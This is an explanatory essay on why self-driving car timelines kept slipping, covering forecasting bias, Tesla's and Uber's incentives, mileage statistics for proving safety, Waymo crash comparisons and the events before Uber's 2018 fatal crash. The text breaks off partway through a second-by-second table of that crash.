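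Flyvbjerg's main argument is that honest forecasters should improve with experience, or at least be too pessimistic about as often as they are too optimistic, yet he found that transport planners kept underestimating costs for decades. Musk's record would also fail this test. But the psychological research weakens the test, because honest people also fail to learn when they explain away each miss. Flyvbjerg could reply that professionals with large sums at stake have more reason to learn than students do. A long run of errors in the same direction therefore can't show whether forecasters are deceiving themselves or other people.

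Self-driving programmes spend for years before they earn anything, so executives have a motive to announce dates that make investors believe in the future product. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021), Tesla raised more than $2 billion in 2019 after Musk made robotaxi predictions that did not come true. Tesla also needed money to build ordinary cars, so the timing doesn't prove that the predictions attracted the investment. Aurora announced its late-2023 date for driverless trucks when it agreed to go public.

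A high share price makes it cheaper to raise more money. It also helps with recruitment, because these companies pay engineers partly in stock. A job offer also looks better if the product is two years away rather than ten.

Tesla had a more direct incentive, because it sold the software in advance. Electrek's *Tesla’s communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released* explains that Tesla promised buyers of the FSD package an eventual update that would make the car fully self-driving. Someone who expects the update next year will pay more for it than someone who expects it in a decade.

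Competition may also push executives to announce early dates. Between December 2015 and October 2016, Tesla, Ford and Lyft all announced dates between 2017 and 2021. An executive who said "2035" would have seemed to admit that the company was behind. However, the companies could have chosen similar dates because they were sincerely mistaken, since all three had seen the same rapid advances in machine vision.

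These incentives can produce unrealistic dates without anyone lying. If investors fund the founder who promises the earliest date, and boards promote the most confident manager, the people who announce dates will mostly be sincere optimists whose internal documents match their public statements.

### What Musk's pay rewards

Musk's pay now depends partly on self-driving cars. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders voted 77% to 23% to award him up to 423.7 million shares. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) divides the award into 12 equal parts. To earn the first, Musk must bring Tesla's market value to $2 trillion and meet any one of 12 operational milestones. To earn the last, he must bring it to $8.5 trillion and meet all 12.

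Two of the milestones concern self-driving: 10 million active FSD subscriptions and one million robotaxis in commercial operation. Tesla must sustain each number as a daily average over three consecutive months. Musk has until September 2035, fifteen years later than he first forecast a million robotaxis.

The definitions are looser than the names suggest. FSD need only provide "autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions", so the supervised version appears to qualify, and a one-off purchase counts as a subscription. A robotaxi must carry passengers "without a human driver in the vehicle". Tesla's board, or a committee of it, decides whether a car with a safety monitor in the passenger seat meets that condition.

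The award also has an exception for outside events, such as regulation, a war or a pandemic. If such an event substantially hinders the self-driving milestones, Musk can earn shares from September 2028 on market value alone, provided the value is high enough on 30-day, six-month and one-year averages.

Announcing a date doesn't help Musk meet the robotaxi milestone, which requires cars in service. It can help with the market-value milestones, because investors value the company according to what they expect, and an early date can raise their expectations. Those milestones use averages, so a brief jump in the share price wouldn't help, but higher expectations that lasted a year would. The award can't explain the forecasts Musk made before 2025, although his 2018 award also had market-value milestones and he was already a large shareholder. At Uber, bonuses rewarded nearer milestones, as a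 later section describes.

### The paradox of legitimacy

A new venture has no track record, so its founders ask people to judge it by its future. *Entrepreneurial Storytelling, Future Expectations, and the Paradox of Legitimacy* (Raghu Garud, Henri Schildt and Theresa Lant, 2014) describes how the stories entrepreneurs tell investors, employees and partners make a venture seem credible and worth supporting. Those stories then become the standard for judging the venture. Because new ventures rarely develop as planned, the expectations that won support are likely to cause disappointment later.

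The details in Ford's 2016 announcement, "high-volume", "no steering wheel" and "2021", made the plan sound far more real than a promise to work on automation would have. They also meant that Ford could not plausibly present a few cars with safety drivers in Miami as the promised product. A vaguer announcement would have carried less risk of embarrassment but might have attracted less support.

Garud and his co-authors proposed a theory but did not measure how often ventures lose support in this way. They also argued that entrepreneurs can recover by revising the story. Tesla's shareholders approved the 2025 award after a decade of missed dates, which suggests that ventures do not always lose legitimacy when they disappoint.

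### What Tesla told the California DMV

One documented conflict allows a partial test of these explanations. In late 2020 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates autonomous vehicles in the state, asked Tesla about City Streets, an FSD feature that steers through junctions and along ordinary roads. Tesla was then testing the feature with a small group of drivers.

Tesla made modest claims for the software in its answers. In a November letter quoted in Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021), Tesla listed things the software could not recognise or respond to, including emergency vehicles, construction zones, road debris and bad weather. In December its associate general counsel, Eric Williams, wrote that Tesla did not expect changes to City Streets that would make the system responsible for the driving. He wrote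 that even the final release would "continue to be an SAE Level 2" feature, which means driver assistance.

In January 2021 Musk told investors he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year. The DMV raised such statements in a call on 9 March with Williams, Autopilot software director CJ Moore and two other Tesla employees. Miguel Acosta, head of the DMV's autonomous vehicles branch, wrote in his notes, "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ." The California DMV (2021) later released the notes after a records request. According to them, Tesla said Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement" when he talked about Level 5, and could not say whether that rate would get the company there by the end of the year.

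Tesla's staff also said on the call that higher levels of automation would need roughly one or two million miles between driver interventions. The pilot had 824 vehicles, 753 of them driven by employees, and had covered a little over 153,000 miles. Even if no driver had intervened, the pilot would have been far too short to demonstrate a rate of one intervention per million miles. Tesla had other data, for instance from highway driving, but a car could not drive itself across a town unless City Streets worked.

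The available evidence from inside Tesla did not support a date in 2021, and at least one senior engineer knew it. Musk's forecast was therefore an overpromise, whether or not he believed it.

Musk's intent is harder to judge. Electrek argued in 2021 that the letters and his forecasts were compatible, because the letters described one feature and he was talking about later software. That reading works for the December letter but less well for the March call, in which the DMV asked directly about Level 5 by the end of the year and Tesla's staff would not endorse it. But "couldn't say" is weaker than "no", and Acosta was paraphrasing, so "engineering reality" may have been Acosta's phrase or Moore's.

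Tesla's staff also had a reason to describe the system modestly to the California DMV. The state requires a permit to test a Level 3 or higher system on public roads, and Electrek saw in the letters "a company actively trying to avoid being regulated". Tesla gained from sounding cautious to the DMV and confident to investors and customers, so the letters aren't reliable just because they were private. The miles driven are better evidence because they don't depend on how Tesla chose to describe the system.

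The notes fit sincere error best of the three explanations. Extrapolating from rates of improvement is almost exactly the first-step fallacy. But it is also the most charitable explanation an employee could have given a regulator for Musk's tweets. The notes offer little evidence that Musk was repeating an internal target, since the staff described no schedule for reaching Level 5.

Musk may still have exaggerated strategically, but showing this would require knowing what Moore and his colleagues had told him before January and what date he used for his own planning. After the records became public in May 2021, Musk almost certainly knew his engineer's view, yet he forecast full autonomy again for 2022 and 2023. He may simply have thought his engineers were too cautious.

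### The case for an ambitious date

Defenders of ambitious dates argue that a comfortable schedule wastes time. They say a team given five years will take at least five, while a team given two may finish in four and will discover the hard problems sooner. An executive who misses every date can therefore still deliver earlier than one who sets cautious dates and meets them. A bold public date may also attract engineers who would find a modest one boring.

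Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, made part of this case for the 2025 award in a video that Tesla filed with regulators, saying that Musk "is motivated by audacious goals". In other campaign material, Tesla (2025) credited its pay awards for Musk with supporting a 17-fold increase in deliveries, from 103,184 vehicles in 2017 to 1,789,226 in 2024. Both statements were advocacy before a vote, and nobody can know how Tesla would have grown under a different award. World demand for electric cars also rose sharply in those years.

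Decades of psychological research by Edwin Locke and Gary Latham show that people given specific, difficult goals usually outperform people told to do their best, although the advantage is smaller for complex tasks. Deadlines also help get work done. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students had been too optimistic about finishing early, but they reported finishing about three-quarters of their projects on the day they were due.

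A deadline can make people work harder on a task they know how to do. It helps less when nobody knows how to do the task, such as building a car that can cope with situations its designers haven't imagined. The deadline for Tesla's June 2025 launch in Austin probably got the service onto the road sooner, but the service opened with safety monitors because the technology wasn't ready to run without them.

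The defence also justifies less than it seems to, because engineers can work towards an ambitious target without customers being given it as a forecast. Announcing the date does help, since fear of embarrassment is a strong motive and a target can't attract recruits who haven't heard of it. But a company can get most of those benefits by calling the date a target and also saying when it actually expects to finish.

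### Forecasting from similar projects

*Planning for the planning fallacy*, published by the Project Management Institute, outlines reference-class forecasting, a method that Kahneman and Dan Lovallo proposed in 2003. The forecaster collects similar projects, works out the distribution of how long they took, and compares the new project with it. If half of comparable projects took more than nine years, planners need a very good explanation for why theirs will take five. Flyvbjerg applied a simpler version, in which planners measure the usual overrun for a type of project and add it to their own estimate.

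The essay *Planning Fallacy*, on the LessWrong forum, recommends asking an experienced outsider and warns that the answer will sound "hideously long". Its main condition is that the new project must be broadly similar to earlier ones.

A few driverless-vehicle programmes can now serve as a reference class for new forecasts. The table gives the approximate time from the start of each programme to its first driverless service.

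| Programme | Started | First driverless service | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (begun at Google) | 2009 | 2020, near Phoenix | 11 to 12 |
| Cruise | 2013 | 2022, San Francisco | 9 |
| Zoox | 2014 | 2025, Las Vegas | 11 |
| Aurora (trucks) | 2017 | 2025, Dallas to Houston | 8 |

The range of eight to twelve years covers only companies that succeeded. Argo AI closed before reaching that point, and Uber and Lyft sold their programmes, so the expected time for a new entrant is longer. However, a company starting today can buy better sensors and computers and hire people who have done it before.

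In 2016, when Ford promised a driverless car in five years, none of the four had finished. But Google had been working on the problem for seven years and still had no driverless service. One unfinished project is a very small sample to forecast from, yet it was enough to make five years look short.

A company with a long enough record can also be its own reference class. If Tesla's announced wait for unsupervised driving in customers' cars kept shrinking at its average rate since December 2015, it would reach zero in early 2032. This crude calculation extrapolates just as Musk did, and it ignores Tesla's unsupervised robotaxi rides, which are a good reason to expect customers to get the feature sooner. But every company believes it has a good reason to expect faster progress. A forecaster can guard against overoptimism by starting from the historical figure and adjusting it only for evidence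 that earlier projects lacked.

There are so few precedents that a single date implies more knowledge than anyone has. A forecast could instead give, for example, a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by the end of 2028 and 90% by 2032. Outsiders could then score a forecaster's record, since about eight in ten outcomes should fall between the 10% and 90% dates.

People tend to make such ranges too narrow. Only 14 of the 37 thesis students finished between their best-case and worst-case dates, and most of the others finished later than the worst case. A range helps only if it is based on past results, because imagining what might go wrong leaves both dates subject to the planning fallacy. Journalists may also report only the early date. A range also makes it harder to raise capital, since a chief executive who says "2028 to 2034" is competing with one who says "next year".

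## Why a successful demonstration can be years from a safe product

Around 2014, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in one of Google's self-driving cars. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. Google's project, by then renamed Waymo, did not open a driverless service to the public until 2020. Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he is now "very unimpressed by demos".

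Karpathy explains the delay between a successful demonstration and a safe product as a "march of nines". A car that completes 90% of its drives without a failure has one nine of reliability, and a car that completes 99% has two. He claims each nine takes about the same amount of work, although it removes only a tenth as many failures as the one before.

The table shows what this means for a passenger who takes ten rides and for a fleet that gives 500,000 rides a week, about as many as Waymo does.

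| Rides without a failure | Chance that ten rides all go well | Failures per week in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 50,000 |
| 99% | 90% | 5,000 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 500 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 50 |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 5 |
| 99.9999% | 99.999% | one every two weeks |

If 99% of rides went without a failure, most passengers would take ten rides without a problem, but the operator would have a failure every two minutes across all its rides. Improving from 99% to 99.99% might take the engineers several years, and passengers would barely notice the difference.

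Many failures, such as a car stopping to wait for help, are only a nuisance, but crashes that injure people have to be far rarer. Waymo estimates that human-driven cars are in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on the streets where it operates. If each trip is five miles, that is one injury crash in about 53,000 trips. Human drivers, including drunk and tired ones, therefore already complete more than 99.99% of trips (four nines) without an injury crash.

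Karpathy thought his team at Tesla had added two or three nines of reliability in five years. At that pace, getting from 90% to 99.9999% would take about eight to twelve years, which matches how long the successful programmes took to launch a driverless service. The match is partly luck, because he wasn't sure of the count and nobody has measured whether each nine takes the same effort.

### Why the remaining failures are hard to find

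In *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, a review of research published up to 2024, Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues found that self-driving cars seemed able to handle standard traffic with satisfactory safety but still failed unexpectedly. Fixing these unexpected failures is most of the remaining work because there are so many kinds of them.

Suppose there are 1,000 different situations that a self-driving car can't handle, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and that each occurs once in ten million miles. Although each is rare, the car will meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average. A test fleet of 100 cars that covers 100,000 miles a week would meet about ten a week. After a year, it would still have met only about 40% of the 1,000 situations.

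Engineers encounter and fix the most common failures first. The remaining failures are rarer, so engineers may wait months for the same situation to recur before they can check a fix on the road. Simulation shortens the wait by letting them replay a situation thousands of times, but only if somebody has recorded or imagined it. Even if Karpathy is right that each additional nine of reliability takes equal engineering work, confirming it takes about ten times as much driving as confirming the one before.

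### Tesla's 2016 video

In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a Model X driving on streets and a highway to the company's headquarters, then parking. According to a caption, the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and was "not doing anything". Musk wrote on Twitter that the car had driven with "no human input at all".

In a sworn deposition in July 2022, Ashok Elluswamy, now Tesla's head of AI, described how the Autopilot team made the video. He was testifying in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Model X hit a highway barrier in 2018 with Autopilot engaged. Reuters reported the testimony in January 2023.

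Elluswamy said the team had made the video at Musk's request. They chose the route in advance, from a house in Menlo Park to Palo Alto, and the car relied on a three-dimensional map of it. Drivers had to take over during practice runs. When the team tried to show the car parking with no driver, it hit a fence in Tesla's car park. At the time, the software in customers' cars could not stop for a red light. Elluswamy said the video was meant to show "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could buy.

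Even if the final take went as the caption described, viewers could not judge how reliable the car was without knowing how many attempts had failed. A film crew needs only one successful run, and a car that completes a route one time in five has an 89% chance of completing it at least once in ten tries.

Tesla reported to the California DMV that its test cars had driven 550 miles in autonomous mode on the state's public roads in 2016, and that drivers had taken over 182 times, or about once every three miles. At that rate, a driver would have had to take over about 900 times on the trip from Los Angeles to New York that Musk forecast in the same month as the video.

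A planned demonstration can also put pressure on a test programme, as a ride for Uber's chief executive did in 2018.

### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

A perfect record doesn't prove that a programme's failure rate is zero, because its cars may not have driven far enough to have a failure. Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how high the rate could still be.

If deaths occur independently at a constant average rate of r per mile, the probability of driving n miles without a death is e⁻ʳⁿ. The 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which a programme would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. At any higher rate, the chance would be smaller. Setting e⁻ʳⁿ = 0.05 gives rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 2.996, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

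At an illustrative human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a programme would need to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. The official US rate was 1.34 in 2022, according to National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) data cited in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). NHTSA's early estimates were 1.20 for 2024 and 1.06 for the first half of 2025. The programme would need 224 million miles without a death at the 2022 rate and 283 million at the 2025 rate, so the required distance grows as people drive more safely.

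Tesla had logged 3.3 million unsupervised robotaxi miles by 21 October 2026. Even with no deaths in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would have been 91 per 100 million miles. At 10 million miles, the total Tesla announced in December, the bound would be 30, or about 28 times the 2025 human rate. A car much safer than a human driver and one much more dangerous would both probably go 10 million miles without killing anyone, so these high bounds don't mean that Tesla's cars are dangerous.

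Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, close to the 283 million required. But it does not publish a separate result for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for statistical significance. The 283 million figure also assumes no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. If researchers count deaths regardless of fault, as Waymo does for injuries, one death raises the requirement to about 448 million miles.

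The national average is also a poor standard for any one city. On surface streets, human drivers in Memphis are in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston, and the national rate is about three times Boston's, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). To show that it was safer than Boston's drivers, a fleet would need roughly three times as many miles without a fatal crash as it would need to beat the national average.

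This argument became well known in 2016, when *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied it to the test fleets of the time. Human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Measuring its death rate to within 20% would take roughly 96 deaths, or about 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that a car was safe before its release.

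Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover the distance needed to demonstrate their safety, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks. A company can hardly put 10,000 driverless cars on the road without releasing the product it is trying to prove safe. Kalra accepted this and wrote that widespread deployment would be the true test.

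### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Testing would take far fewer miles if it counted an event more common than deaths. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), posted to a safety engineers' mailing list within days of the RAND report, proposed counting crashes instead. Bishop read from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough, which is 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each.

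The rule of three gives similar results for the human crash rates that Waymo uses on its data page. The first three rows are for city streets where Waymo operates, and the last is the national rate.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles without an event needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
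| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0106 | 283 million |

No large fleet avoids every crash, because other drivers will hit its cars. So researchers compare the fleet's crash count with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

The newest peer-reviewed comparison, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, is by Waymo's own researchers, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. It covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 in the counties that contain Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are at least twice the average, and Waymo does a much larger share of its driving at night than people do, so the researchers weighted the human rates to match where and when Waymo's cars drove.

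| Crash outcome | Waymo's rate compared with matched human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| Airbag deployment | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

The weighting helps Waymo because it raises the human rates by 41% to 71%. But even without it, Waymo's injury-crash rate would be at least 69% lower than the human rate.

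The study also covers only surface streets in four counties. The human drivers include people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so the result doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Many also drove older cars with fewer safety features. Swiss Re, an insurer working with Waymo, addressed this point by comparing Waymo's claims with those for newer cars. As summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than the newer cars over 25.3 million miles, almost the same as the 92% reduction against all cars.

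Empty cars could also make Waymo's injury record look better, since nobody inside them can get hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show how much of the drop in injury crashes comes from cars being empty.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of 68% for all such crashes and 81% for those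 with injuries, very close to Waymo's own estimate.

The IIHS results varied a lot by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. The researchers also had to judge from short written descriptions whether a person would have called the police. They could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the study included no freeway driving, where people have 22% of their police-reported crashes.

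Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same city streets. They are weaker evidence about deaths. Fewer injury crashes should mean fewer deaths, but a self-driving car could have a rare, lethal fault that hardly shows up among minor crashes.

Almost all of this evidence also came after the launch. When Waymo opened its service near Phoenix to the public in October 2020, its cars there had driven about 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. Even if none of those miles had ended in an injury, by the rule of three the true rate could have been as high as 46 injury crashes per million miles, about 24 times the human rate in Phoenix. Waymo therefore had to rely on supervised driving, simulation and engineering analysis. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced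 one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how realistically the simulation reproduced the crashes.

### When earlier miles stop counting

The rule of three assumes a constant rate, which requires the car and its surroundings to stay the same. In the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who had reworked the RAND problem with colleagues called this the best possible case for the evidence. A claim that fails even under these conditions is certainly too optimistic. The group instead asked how much safe driving adds to engineers' prior confidence. They found that strong claims were still hard to prove and depended heavily on that prior confidence.

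Most software updates leave most of a self-driving car's behaviour unchanged, so miles driven on earlier releases are still useful evidence, but an update can introduce a fault that those miles could not have revealed. Waymo pools the results from all its releases because smaller samples would give less certain answers. A release that stayed in service for eight weeks at Waymo's spring 2026 average of 3.9 million miles a week would cover about 31 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 118 injury crashes over that distance, which is enough to detect a release that crashes as often as people do, but far from enough to assess its rate of fatal crashes.

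The larger a software update is, the less useful earlier driving data is for judging the new version. Electrek reported that Musk has described Tesla's planned FSD 15 as a "complete overhaul of the software architecture". If that is accurate, miles driven with version 14 will be fairly weak evidence of how version 15 performs.

Roads, weather and other drivers differ from city to city. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 90% below the human rate in San Francisco but 65% below it in Los Angeles, although the software is broadly the same. All 271.3 million miles in its published total come from five metropolitan areas, none of which gets much snow. The results from Phoenix are a reason to expect Waymo to do well in Denver, but they don't measure how it drives on ice.

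Removing the safety driver has the largest effect, because a supervised safety record reflects both the driver and the software. If the software made one crash-causing mistake every 10,000 miles and the safety driver caught 99% of them, the car would crash once per million miles, about a quarter of the human rate in the IIHS study. Without the safety driver, it would crash 100 times per million miles, about 25 times the human rate. A company can estimate the driverless crash rate in advance by simulating what would have happened after each takeover, but its safety claim then depends on the simulation as well as the miles driven.

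### What ten billion miles would measure

In January 2026 Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving would need roughly 10 billion miles of training data, because "reality has a super long tail of complexity". This is the same problem Karpathy described. In 10 billion miles, a situation that occurs once every ten million miles should turn up about 1,000 times, which is plenty to train on, but one that occurs once every billion miles should turn up about ten times.

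The number is also close to RAND's 8.8 billion, but RAND was counting miles that a car had driven by itself, while Tesla's total consists almost entirely of FSD (Supervised) miles. The total measures how much driving Tesla can learn from, and it would be the same whether drivers had taken over every ten miles or every million. Miles between interventions, the measure Tesla's staff gave the California DMV in 2021, would be a much better indication of whether the software was ready.

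Musk's figure of ten billion miles makes more sense as a rough estimate for cars that customers could use almost anywhere than as a general requirement for driverless operation. Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads when it launched in 2020, although it had a small operating area, detailed maps and more kinds of sensor than Tesla. Tesla began carrying some Austin passengers without a safety monitor in the same month that Musk gave the figure.

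Tesla was approaching 10 billion miles of customer driving in April 2026, when Electrek covered its earnings call, and was on pace to pass that total within weeks. Customers still don't have unsupervised driving, which Tesla now expects to offer in 2027.

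## How pressure for a demonstration shaped safety decisions at Uber

In early 2018 Uber was working towards a driverless taxi service by the end of the year, although its test cars still needed a human to take over every few miles. On 18 March one of those cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. In the months before the crash, while its managers were preparing a ride to impress a new chief executive, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one and restricted the software's ability to brake hard.

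The evidence comes mainly from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, and from Business Insider. The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's data and examined how Uber ran its tests. Later in 2018, Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees of the self-driving unit and read some of its internal emails. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) doesn't mention the chief executive's ride, the launch date or staff bonuses. Any link between the deadline and the crash therefore depends largely on what employees told journalists.

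### A new chief executive and an early date

Dara Khosrowshahi took over Uber in August 2017 and considered closing the self-driving unit, which was expensive and well behind Waymo. He decided to keep it after talking to its head, Eric Meyhofer. Business Insider's sources said the unit's leaders still feared Khosrowshahi would cancel it, which would have ended some very well-paid jobs. Meyhofer liked to say that the unit needed to "sizzle", and its leaders planned to take Khosrowshahi for a ride around April 2018 and to hold a big public demonstration at the end of the year.

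According to Jalopnik's *Uber Wanted To Put You In A Driverless Car*, Khosrowshahi told the New Yorker after the crash that the unit had been working towards a driverless service by the end of 2018. Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking* gives mid-2019 as the goal Uber had expressed earlier. The 2018 date therefore looks like an internal target, and the engineers may have been under more pressure than the public date implied.

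Matousek, summarising the New York Times, reported that Uber's cars were struggling to meet the unit's goal of averaging 13 miles between interventions. Waymo reported an average of more than 5,500 miles between interventions in California in 2017, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Waymo left out routine takeovers.

Uber had set an unrealistic target before. In autumn 2016 Anthony Levandowski, who then led the programme, told engineers to prepare cars to run in San Francisco with nobody behind the wheel by January 2017. Engineers objected, and Uber instead opened a trial with a safety driver and a second employee in each car, as Anand reported in *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*.

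### One person instead of two

Until autumn 2017, the safety driver watched the road while a colleague in the passenger seat recorded the software's mistakes on a laptop. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to the safety driver. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough for one person and that the change let it run more test cars. Its total test mileage rose from one million in September to more than three million by the time of the crash.

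Some employees warned managers that a person working alone would find it harder to stay alert for hours. After the crash, Uber said the second employee had been there to collect feedback, not to keep the car safe. That was a fair description of the job, but the NTSB concluded that a second person could also have noticed hazards and reminded the driver of her duties. Removing the second employee also meant that the only person watching the road sometimes had to look away to use the tablet.

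### At most one "bad experience"

In November 2017 Eric Hanson, a member of the product team, asked engineers in a document to measure ride comfort. The document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride at the year-end demonstration. Uber used the term for hard braking, forceful jerks and anything else that might startle a passenger. It separately counted "critical" interventions, in which the driver took over to avoid harm or damage.

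Comfort and safety didn't always improve together. According to leaked figures published by MyJoyOnline, the average distance between critical interventions rose from 125 miles in early February 2017 to 196 miles in early March. The distance between bad experiences had fallen from 4.5 miles in mid-January to two miles by February, and stayed there into March. The weekly numbers were too erratic to establish a trend, but a manager who looked only at comfort would have thought the cars were getting worse.

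The new requirement was demanding. If bad experiences occurred at random, on average once every two miles, an 11-mile ride would typically have five or six, and only about one ride in 40 would have no more than one. The cars had probably improved by November, but a developer still called the requirement "an awfully high bar to meet".

Two days after Hanson's document, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They said a sudden manoeuvre could cause a crash if other drivers weren't paying attention and the safety driver didn't take over in time. They wrote that it was therefore "better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation" and to rely on the safety driver in an emergency. A few weeks later they restored some of the car's ability to swerve, but not its ability to brake hard.

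Uber similarly told the NTSB that it wanted to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. Its crash records make the concern credible. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the Uber from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those followed unnecessary braking.

In March 2018, Uber's software restricted braking in emergencies, which it defined as situations where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software held off braking for one second, or until the driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. No alarm sounded at the start of that second. After the delay, the car would brake up to its limits only if doing so could still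 prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually, even if braking harder would have made the impact less severe.

Whenever Uber's system was driving, it also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. Uber and Volvo explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and that the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

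Several employees also blamed bonuses that rewarded some staff for reaching milestones quickly, whether or not they had tested carefully. Uber said that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had since abolished them. In its safety report, Uber conceded that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". For example, a safety driver may hesitate to take over if managers judge a programme by how far its cars travel without human help.

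### The warnings in March

On 13 March, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing-operations group, sent the unit's leaders an 890-word email. Efrati first reported the email in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. Miller warned that the software was dangerous and that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". In February, a car had been damaged nearly every other day. He thought the cars shouldn't be "hitting things every 15,000 miles", according to Fortune (2018).

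According to Smart Cities Dive, Miller also complained that Uber had not promptly investigated several incidents, including one in which a car drove along the pavement. He wrote that some safety drivers appeared not to have been properly vetted or trained, and that Uber rarely dismissed drivers for repeated infractions. In *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, Corbett (2018) quotes his request that the unit "work on establishing a culture rooted in safety".

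Miller's collision rate is much higher than the one in Uber's records. Uber reported 37 crashes and incidents to the NTSB over roughly three million miles, or about one per 80,000 miles. But those records cover only autonomous driving, and Miller may have included damage from when people were driving, or bumps too minor to log.

A couple of days before the crash, one of the lead safety drivers also emailed Meyhofer a long list of complaints about how Uber ran the driver programme. Drivers objected to long hours, to giving feedback that led to no changes and, above all, to working alone. Meyhofer had little time to reform the programme, but within a day he could have stopped the tests or put a second person back in each car. If the employees' earlier warnings had reached him, he had also had months to consider whether drivers should work alone.

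All seven of Business Insider's sources said engineers knew the software had trouble recognising some objects, including pedestrians, or predicting where they would go.

### The crash, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March, a modified Volvo XC90 was travelling north on Mill Avenue at about 45 mph, the speed limit. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Herzberg, who was 49, was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk, on a dry road with working streetlights.

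| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it predicted she would go | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction | Radar detected her |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Nowhere | Lidar, a laser sensor, detected her |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere | |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the left lane | |
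| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
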